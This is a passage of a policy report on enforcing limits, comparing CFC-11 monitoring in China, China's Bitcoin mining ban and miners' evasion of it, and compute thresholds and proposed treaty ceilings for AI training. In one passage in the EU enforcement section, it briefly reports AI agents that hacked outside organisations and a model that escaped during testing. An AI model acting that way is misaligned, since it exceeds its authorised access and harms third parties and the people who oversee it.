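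From June 2019 the environment ministry kept inspectors at all 16 companies, in two-week shifts, to follow the liquid through purification, storage and sale. It also ordered the companies to install meters that measure output continuously. Seven had installed them by the end of September, and the other nine were due to finish by the end of the year. An official told China's State Council that the meters would send their readings to the ministry's monitoring platform.

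The government couldn't ban carbon tetrachloride outright, because manufacturers legally use large amounts of it to make modern refrigerants, as Cooling Post reports. A meter measures how much carbon tetrachloride leaves the plant, but officials still have to check what the buyer does with it.

### Why emissions fell again

Two papers in *Nature* in early 2021 showed that the rise in CFC-11 emissions had reversed. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) from 2018 to 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than before the rise. Researchers could confirm the fall without relying on Chinese enforcement figures because the stations at Gosan and Hateruma, which had recorded the increase, also recorded the decline.

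The new controls on carbon tetrachloride came too late to explain most of the fall in emissions. Emissions in eastern China had been falling since 2017, but inspectors did not reach the 16 companies until June 2019, and the meters came later. Exposure, raids and the fear of more raids are more likely causes, although the timing does not show which mattered most. The meters may have done more to keep production down afterwards.

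Not all of the illegal gas has reached the air. UNEP estimates that it added about 300,000 tonnes, or 20%, to the CFC-11 stored in foam, which will leak for decades unless somebody destroys it. UNEP expects only a small delay in the recovery of the ozone layer if production stays low.

### Monitoring and its gaps in 2025 and 2026

China has since extended its controls along the supply chain. A national plan of April 2025 tightened the quotas for carbon tetrachloride used as feedstock and proposed closer monitoring of by-products, according to Peking University's *Key Breakthroughs in CCl₄ Emission Source Apportionment Research Support Ozone Protection Efforts*. ChemRadar, a compliance service, reports that sellers of ready-mixed polyols must now label them with the controlled substances they contain and the company that supplied them. IGSD, an American environmental nonprofit, adds in *China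 Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* that officials will compare data from several agencies to choose whom to inspect.

International monitoring has been slower to improve. In 2021 the members asked for options to fill the gaps, and in July 2026 the Fund approved $9.25 million for three regional pilot projects and another $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) also records that the World Meteorological Organization will help carry out the work. The money is about 2% of the cost of the World Bank's programme in China. Until new stations open, an illegal plant in an unmonitored region could add to global emissions without anyone being able to locate it. NOAA has also warned that several satellite instruments that track ozone and related gases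 will soon be retired.

A discrepancy can last long after scientists have found it, as it has with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making HCFC-22. In 2023, emissions measured in the air exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, according to EFCTC (2025), a European industry group. That gap is nearly as large as the CFC-11 increase that caused the alarm in 2018. China requires companies that generate large amounts of such by-products to install automatic monitors connected to the government's system, IGSD (2024) reports. But the Protocol's technical panel was still working on the problem in September 2026, in its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (TEAP, 2026).

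Emissions that violators cannot suppress can expose cheating that no official record shows, though perhaps only after years and only where instruments are close enough to trace the emissions to their source. To find and stop the producers, governments also need informants, inspections and control of an input that few companies make.

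## China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China tried to shut down every Bitcoin mining machine in the country. This is the closest precedent for a cap on AI compute because the government was trying to get rid of computers. It could also reach most of them through a state-owned electricity grid. Many of the machines stopped within weeks, but some soon reappeared abroad and others ran secretly in China, which still does an estimated 12% of the world's Bitcoin mining.

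### How mining works

Bitcoin transactions are recorded in a shared public record rather than by a bank. About every ten minutes, one miner somewhere in the world wins the right to add a batch of transactions, called a block, to the record and earns new bitcoins for doing so. To win, the miner's machine must find a number that gives a low enough result when put through a fixed formula, and the only known way to find one is to keep guessing. The hash rate is the number of guesses made per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion (10^18) guesses per second.

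Anyone can estimate the world's hash rate from the public record. Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty so that somebody wins about every 600 seconds. If each guess has a 1 in 10^23 chance of winning, the world's machines must be making about this many guesses:

10^23 ÷ 600 ≈ 1.67 × 10^20 per second, or 167 EH/s

An estimate for a single day is rough. Miners add about 144 blocks on an average day, but chance alone often moves that number up or down by 12, or 8%. The total also leaves out machines that are switched off, so it measures only operating capacity, and it doesn't show where the machines are.

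Commercial miners use chips that can do only this calculation. Electricity is one of the miners' main costs, so in China they set up near the coal plants of Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and the hydropower stations of Sichuan and Yunnan. Some local governments attracted them with tax breaks and cheap power. By April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's mining.

### The shutdown orders of 2021

In May 2021 a committee of the State Council promised a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. The provinces acted first, in different ways:

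- Inner Mongolia proposed on 25 May to revoke the licences of telecoms and internet companies that mined, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021). Its draft rules also covered data centres and even cybercafes.
- A prefecture in Xinjiang told officials on 9 June to close the mines in one large industrial park by 2 p.m. that day, as The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021) reports.
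- Yunnan went after mines that bought electricity directly from power stations instead of through the state grid, but did not ban mining itself, according to Fortune (2021).
- Sichuan ordered all its mines to close on 18 June.

Ye and Feng, in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*, describe how Sichuan enforced the ban. The province gave the State Grid, the national electricity company, two days to close 26 companies that inspectors had identified as likely miners. The provincial planning agency tracked electricity use and reported it daily. Power suppliers had another five days to investigate their other customers and had to immediately cut off any miners they found.

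Most of the 26 were in government-approved industrial parks, so officials knew where to find them. Many smaller mines bought electricity from private hydropower plants and never appeared in the State Grid's accounts, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown* (2021). Sichuan's order covered these plants too, but relied on them to report their own customers.

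In September eleven central agencies extended the ban to the whole country. They prohibited new mines and told provinces to phase out existing ones. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) reports that the rules barred power companies from supplying mines and specifically warned small hydropower plants. Banks had to stop financing miners, and nobody could run a mine under the name of a data centre. The government would also include the ban on new mines in its assessments of how well local officials were saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

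Mines awaiting closure had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia charged 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, on top of ordinary commercial prices of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 yuan. An Antminer S19, a common mining machine, uses about 78 kilowatt-hours a day, so these surcharges cost its owner 23, 78 and 156 yuan a day. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022) cites an estimate that a machine earned a daily profit of about 170 yuan. On that estimate, even Sichuan's surcharge would have left a small profit, so cutting off the power was the stronger measure. Electricity suppliers also could not apply a surcharge to mines they had not identified.

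Chinese courts also stopped enforcing mining contracts. In a case the Supreme People's Court publicised in 2023, a company sued the operator of its machines for 5.3 million yuan of mining income lost during power cuts. The court ruled the contract void and awarded the company nothing. Miners who rented space at someone else's site therefore had no legal protection if the host cheated them.

### Tracing miners through the internet

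Most miners join a mining pool, a service that combines its members' guesses and shares out the winnings. Their machines must stay connected to the pool over the internet. Investigators can trace these connections to a location and then to an electricity account, as Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains.

Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses connected to mining, a fifth of them in public institutions. The miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01% of the province's electricity. That averages 58 kilowatt-hours a day per address, less than one S19 mining machine uses, so the search mostly found very small operations.

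Forkast reports that authorities in neighbouring Zhejiang found 4,699 internet addresses and linked 183 of them to 78 state bodies. Inspectors made surprise visits to 20 of these bodies and found that 14 were mining deliberately. Across the whole investigation, they counted 34 deliberate miners and 32 bodies whose computers were mining because of malware. They seized 68 machines and penalised 48 people. Inspectors could trace an address to a computer, but they still had to find out who had set it to mine.

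Mining continued despite these searches. Qihoo 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company, detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021. That month the state planning agency said it would focus on industrial-scale mines and state-owned bodies, according to *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021).

Some local governments also made data centres responsible for mining by their customers. In June 2022 Shanghai's economy and planning commissions told every data-centre operator in the city to check its sites, stop any mining there and sign a public pledge not to allow it. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

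The most senior official to be punished was Xiao Yi, the former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) reports that Xiao supported a mining company that used a tenth of the city's electricity. The company posed as a cloud-computing business, and Xiao told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect. In 2023, a court sentenced him to life in prison both for supporting the company and for taking about 125 million yuan in bribes, so the sentence does not show what an official risked for tolerating a mine alone.

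### What the hash rate showed

The main evidence on whether the ban worked comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The world's hash rate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

China's reported share of Bitcoin's global hash rate fell to zero in July and August 2021. It jumped to 22.29% in September, the month of the national ban, and was 21.11% in January 2022. China's hash rate rose between September and January, from 30.47 EH/s to about 39.6 EH/s, but its share fell slightly because the whole network grew faster.

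The Cambridge researchers estimated these shares from the locations of miners' internet connections, which four mining pools gave them in aggregate. Miners can hide their location with a proxy, a server that forwards their traffic under its own address. Proxies probably explain why Germany appeared to have 3.06% of the world's mining and Ireland 1.97%, even though the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

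They doubted that Chinese miners had gone from nothing to a fifth of the world's mining in a month, because finding or building so many hidden sites takes longer. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining through the summer behind foreign proxies, then switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. A nearby proxy is also slightly more profitable, since a miner with a slow connection is more likely to lose a reward to a competitor whose block spreads first.

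The Cambridge figures support this explanation. They imply a world total of about 121 EH/s in August and 137 EH/s in September. If all of China's 30 EH/s had been newly switched on, miners in other countries would have had to switch off about 14 EH/s that month, though many were expanding. The reported American hash rate also fell by about 5 EH/s in September, as would be expected if some miners in China had stopped disguising their location as American. Changes in the pools' membership could have had a similar effect, so the calculation can't show exactly how much mining had continued.

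But a proxy hides only a machine's location, and the machine's guesses still count towards the world total, so the collapse in June shows that many machines did stop. The one-day low probably exaggerates how many, because the total had fallen by more than 130 EH/s, while China's 46% share of the world's mining before the ban was only about 90 EH/s.

### Where the machines went

China had mostly shut the machines down without destroying them, so their owners could sell them or ship them abroad, much as developers can move a planned data centre to another country. In 2021 a North American mining executive told The Information that Chinese miners were selling machines second-hand or moving them to places like Kazakhstan. The executive's company planned to add 100,000 machines within a year, enough for about 10 EH/s.

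*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives more recent estimates from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining-services company Luxor. The table compares them with Cambridge's figures.

| Country | August 2021 (EH/s) | January 2022 (EH/s) | Third quarter of 2026 (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 | 345 |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 | 162 |
| China | 0 | 39.6 | 115 |
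| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 | 24 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 | 15 |
| World | 121 | 188 | 940 |

Kazakhstan gained from the ban at first, but the new mines came with power shortages. Its government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones, and by 2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten mining countries. The United States gained far more. Cambridge also cites research suggesting that the move abroad worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint, although saving energy and cutting carbon emissions were among China's main reasons for the ban.

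### Mining in China in 2025 and 2026

Reuters reported in November 2025 that mining was recovering in China, helped by surplus data-centre capacity in Xinjiang. It cited estimates of China's share of the world's mining from two data companies, 14% from Hashrate Index and 15% to 20% from CryptoQuant. Industry sources quoted in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) said brokers had been shipping large batches of machines to Xinjiang that year, but no public data breaks down China's total by region.

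These estimates are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. According to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, Hashrate Index combines data from mining pools with data on sales of mining machines and the software installed on them. The Cambridge centre's more recent *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* relies on a survey of 49 companies with about half the world's hash rate, and secret miners in Xinjiang are unlikely to answer such a survey.

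Hashrate Index estimated that China had 12.2% of the world's hash rate, or about 115 EH/s, by the third quarter of 2026. That is more than China had before the ban, although newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. China's hash rate had fallen by a fifth from 145 EH/s in late 2025. Philpot attributes the decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, but some of it must have had other causes, because the price of bitcoin had halved since October 2025 and miners everywhere were switching off old machines. In the latest quarter China's hash rate fell by 4%, less than the world's 6.3%.

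Events in December 2025 show how hard it is to measure enforcement from the world's total hash rate. Jack Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote that the total had dropped by about 100 EH/s, or 8%, in a day, and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, quotes an anonymous source who also put the loss at about 100 EH/s and said the central government had ordered inspections.

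But the pools' own reports showed that two pools serving mainly North American miners had lost about 200 EH/s, as cold weather led American mines to cut their power use. Chinese-origin pools had lost about 100 EH/s, but they have members worldwide. Within days the combined total was only about 20 EH/s below its earlier level. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) concluded that the lasting loss in Xinjiang was in the low tens of EH/s. It added that some miners may have switched off for the inspections and quietly come back, in which case both accounts could be right.

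### Evasion and official tolerance

Some of this mining survived because the authorities could not find it. An industry insider told the South China Morning Post that miners hid their internet traffic and avoided using too much power in one place so the electricity company would not notice. Small private power plants also helped them stay off the grid.

Other mines probably survived because officials let them. Harper writes that favouritism towards people close to the Communist Party allowed some mining to continue. TheEnergyMag reported that the authorities tolerated mines in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as their owners kept quiet. It also reported that the December inspections may have begun because some owners boasted about their sites on social media. Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed people in the industry.

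The amount of electricity involved makes it more plausible that some mines are tolerated rather than hidden. Harper's article gives estimates of 1.3 to 2 gigawatts for 100 EH/s of mining. At that rate, China's 115 EH/s would need roughly 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts, about the output of one or two large nuclear reactors. A few machines in a warehouse can escape notice, but the companies selling this much power must know about at least some of the mines. Local officials may also prefer a paying miner to an empty data centre. Nobody has published figures that separate hidden mines from tolerated ones.

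The government has not relaxed the ban. In February 2026, eight authorities again ordered provinces to close existing mines and prohibited new ones. They also barred makers of mining machines from selling them in China, according to iTiger's *Eight Chinese Authorities Issue Enhanced Virtual Currency Regulations*. A few manufacturers are easier to watch than thousands of mines, but the sales ban does not affect machines already installed.

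### How mining machines differ from AI chips

A specialised Bitcoin machine has only one use, so an inspector who finds it running knows what it is doing. AI chips are more like graphics processors, which have many legitimate uses. The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021) describes how Zhejiang's investigators found such processors mining in public bodies. Their connections to mining networks exposed the miners. A company training an AI model on its own chips does not need to contact an outside service like a mining pool.

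In other ways miners have more freedom than AI developers. Each guess is independent of the others, so a miner can switch off thousands of machines when inspectors arrive and lose only the income from those hours. The machines exchange little data with the pool, so a remote site with a poor internet connection is good enough. The chips used to train a large model have to exchange results constantly, so they usually need very fast links, although engineers can spread some training over several sites. If a chip fails or loses power, the developer may have to restart the run from its last saved copy. Inference is closer to mining, because separate copies of a model can answer users from different places.

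Miners also lose much less than AI developers do by scattering their machines. A single mining machine can earn money wherever electricity is cheap, but a handful of AI chips would need years to finish one large training run. Small hidden sites can therefore sustain a mining industry much more easily than they can train a leading AI model.

AI has no public total like Bitcoin's hash rate. Bitcoin's record let outsiders see that mining had recovered, much as air samples let scientists see that CFC-11 emissions had risen. A training run leaves no such record, so a developer could carry one out in secret without changing any public statistic.

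A site's electricity use is also not enough to tell mining from AI. American mining companies are already installing AI chips at their sites, and Philpot counts more than $70 billion in announced contracts for AI and similar computing among listed miners.

Cutting off electricity stopped many known mines quickly, but owners who kept their machines could move them or switch them back on. A lasting ban also requires local officials to close the mines they know about, even those they benefit from.

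## Legal thresholds and proposed ceilings on AI training compute

China banned Bitcoin mining at any scale, whereas the main AI laws in Europe and the United States allow developers to train models of any size if they meet certain duties. These laws use a compute threshold to identify the developers of the largest models and give them extra duties. A ceiling would forbid training runs above a certain size, but so far ceilings exist only in proposals.

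The figures in these laws and proposals range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 10^24 FLOP in a month, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes about 10,000 H100s, 10^26 takes 100,000 and 10^27 takes a million.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
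| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model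 counts as "general-purpose", a status that brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

California's law has applied since January 2026. Like New York's, it counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easier to check than total compute, because large companies already have audited accounts. The fines are much smaller than the EU's. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million for a first violation in New York.

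All three laws rely on developers to count their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the main approaches, reports that the EU has no independent technical means of checking a reported figure or detecting an unreported run. A 2023 US executive order created a second source of information by requiring cloud companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, if the chips had fast connections. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

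The EU has been able to enforce its rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw the model (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

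On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, who may be the most likely to expose a false compute figure. By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That case depends on what the agents did and whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing, so it will not show whether the AI Office can catch a developer that understates its compute.

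### How developers count training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to choose their own method. They can work from their chips and running time, or from the model's design, using an approximation that suits many language models:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

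The developer has to believe that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. It could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

Deciding what to include is harder than the arithmetic. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models have written. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "parent", and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. A separate "reward model" often does the scoring. The European Commission (2025) treats these as follows:

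| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
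| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large parent model, then 5 × 10^24 to train a small model that imitates it, including the compute for generating the examples. The small model may have much of the parent's ability, but its training compute is only half the threshold. The parent is covered if the developer puts it on the EU market. The Commission could designate the small model too, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

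If the teacher model's compute counted in full, however, a small and fairly weak model would cross the threshold simply because its teacher was large.

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on that developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek needed to train its V3 model from scratch.

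### The draft treaty's ceiling

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has four limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- A run below 10^22 FLOP needs neither.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that existed before the treaty.

The last limit applies to models that are already too big. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take back published weights, but they could stop large organisations from improving these models much further. The limit is about 33 times stricter than the threshold at which the EU would treat someone modifying a 10^25-FLOP model as its developer.

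For a run that needs approval, the process would work like this:

1. Before training starts, the country reports the run to an international technical body and provides the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. Both countries' inspectors have to approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes.
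4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if it shows worrying abilities.

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. The proposed system is much more intrusive than the EU's, which lets a developer report a model up to two weeks after it crosses the threshold. It also relies far less on the developer's own count, because inspectors see the code and the chips before the run begins.

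The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is meant to catch anyone who skips this process. It applies to any group of chips that are in the same place, work on the same job or are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second. A second limit, on memory, makes it harder to spread one large run over many small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. They get two years rather than five because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but let the chip work twice as fast.

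So the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the approval rule in just over a week without anybody noticing. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size seemed harmless with the methods of 2025. They set the ceiling itself below the level they considered dangerous to leave a margin for better methods.

Developers cannot lower their totals by changing the number format. The draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, while the EU counts every operation equally.

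The head of the technical body could change any of these figures immediately if there was a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to it. Countries could respond to a violation first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then with other action to disrupt the project. They could also limit how many AI chips the world's factories make each year, which would cap the growth of capacity.

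The draft puts no ceiling on inference. Scher and colleagues explain that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the development of superintelligence by themselves, so it was enough to stop people from training better ones. That assumption is less sound now that, as Amodei has warned, AI helps to build its successors. If existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors have to know what the models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive.

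### Higher ceilings

Other researchers would allow much larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them. Four include figures: the draft by Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre; and the plan for a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025).

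| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No ban, but monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not given | Not given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

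Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling, so their figure is less firm than the others.

In *A Narrow Path*, the limit on cluster speed matters more than the limit on total training compute. The fastest cluster it allows, at 40% utilisation, would need about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a cluster running at that limit could reach the training ceiling in under ten months.

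A high ceiling is easier to enforce because few organisations can break it. A developer would need a million H100s to perform 10^27 FLOP in a month, and that many are very hard to hide. It would need only a thousand to perform 10^24, so with a ceiling that low, inspectors would have to watch many more companies and buildings. But the higher ceiling is only useful if the models it allows, such as those trained with 10^26 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP, are safe, and nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

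### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

A limit on FLOP, like a limit on a fishing boat's engine power, becomes less restrictive as techniques improve. The draft treaty uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, developers could match a 10^24-FLOP model with 10^22 FLOP and would no longer need approval.

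The chip limit would weaken just as fast. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, but they do not want governments to monitor those.

Progress also sometimes comes in sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Their estimate of that average, threefold a year, predates the recent growth in research done by AI, so progress may now be faster.

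A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, but this computing is inference and does not count towards the training total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, concludes that such methods have weakened the link between initial training compute and ability. Reinforcement learning further blurs the line between training and inference, because a model that practises a task by generating thousands of attempts is doing the same kind of computing as a model serving customers. Frequent updates also make it hard to tell whether a developer has made a new model or only modified an old one.

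### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will soon select the wrong models. Small new models often beat large old ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, outperformed the previous year's Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters. Hooker also doubted that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. If governments do use thresholds, Hooker wanted them to adjust the figures as models change and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

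Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of thresholds the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They recommended using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can in principle check it, and a compute threshold spares small companies because large runs are expensive. But they thought regulators should decide which safety measures a model needs by testing its abilities, not by measuring its compute.

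The two positions are largely compatible. Hooker's evidence shows that compute is a poor measure of danger, but Heim and Koessler need it only to be an easy way to choose what to test. The EU's system fits their argument fairly well, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed.

Hooker's objections are much stronger against a ceiling than against a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, but a ceiling prevents the model from being trained. If a dangerous model falls below the ceiling, its developer may train it without any tests. The draft treaty reduces this second problem by monitoring runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards.

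Supporters of a ceiling reply that no better measure exists. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. These are good reasons to base a ban on compute rather than ability tests, but they don't help anyone choose between a ceiling of 10^24 and one of 10^27.

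### Raising a filter and lowering a ceiling

A filter and a ceiling have to move in opposite directions over time. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, according to figures that Ansari cites, so a fixed filter catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Erben and colleagues think a filter should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and Ansari reports that they recommend raising the EU's figure to 10^26. But a ceiling that is supposed to keep excluding the same abilities has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If both trends continued, the two figures would separate quickly:

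| Years from the start | Filter for the largest models | Ceiling on a fixed level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

A government therefore could not turn the EU's threshold into a ceiling just by banning what the law now regulates, because the rules for updating the threshold would be wrong for a ceiling.

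Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the ceiling regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a given score on broad ability tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. If the lowest compute used to reach that score had been 10^25 FLOP and a new model needed only 4 × 10^24, the ceiling would fall to 4 × 10^24 or lower, since the tests are imprecise and the panel would want a margin. But the panel would need to learn of such improvements, and a developer that expected each one to tighten its own limit would have a reason not to disclose it.

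Lower ceilings also create more places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail, because a smaller illegal site looks more like an ordinary building. Monitoring chips that inspectors know about would become more expensive but would still work.

Scher and colleagues would try to slow the fall by restricting research. Their draft covers research on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, training them outside monitored sites, improving chip manufacturing and designing more efficient chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

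Each country would have to punish violations, while the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention. AI agents make research harder to monitor because they have no employment to track and can do research on the same chips that serve customers.

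Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and propose them only because a ceiling would otherwise become less and less effective. It is unknown how long the restrictions would delay that decline, and therefore how long any ceiling would remain enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work.

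## Limits on building data centres

Several governments have already restricted the building of data centres, mostly to protect power grids, land or household bills. Few of these limits were meant to slow AI, but they show what happens when a government restricts the buildings that house AI chips.

Data centre capacity is usually measured in megawatts (MW) of electrical power. The figure may refer to IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers alone, or to total demand, which also includes cooling and other equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total electricity use to the computers' use, so a site with 100 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.3 draws 130 MW.

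### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

In 2019 Singapore told the industry that it was pausing new data centres. Data centres used 7% of the island's electricity by 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics (2022). The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) says the government had approved 768 MW of IT capacity on industrial state land in five years, up from 307 MW in the five years before.

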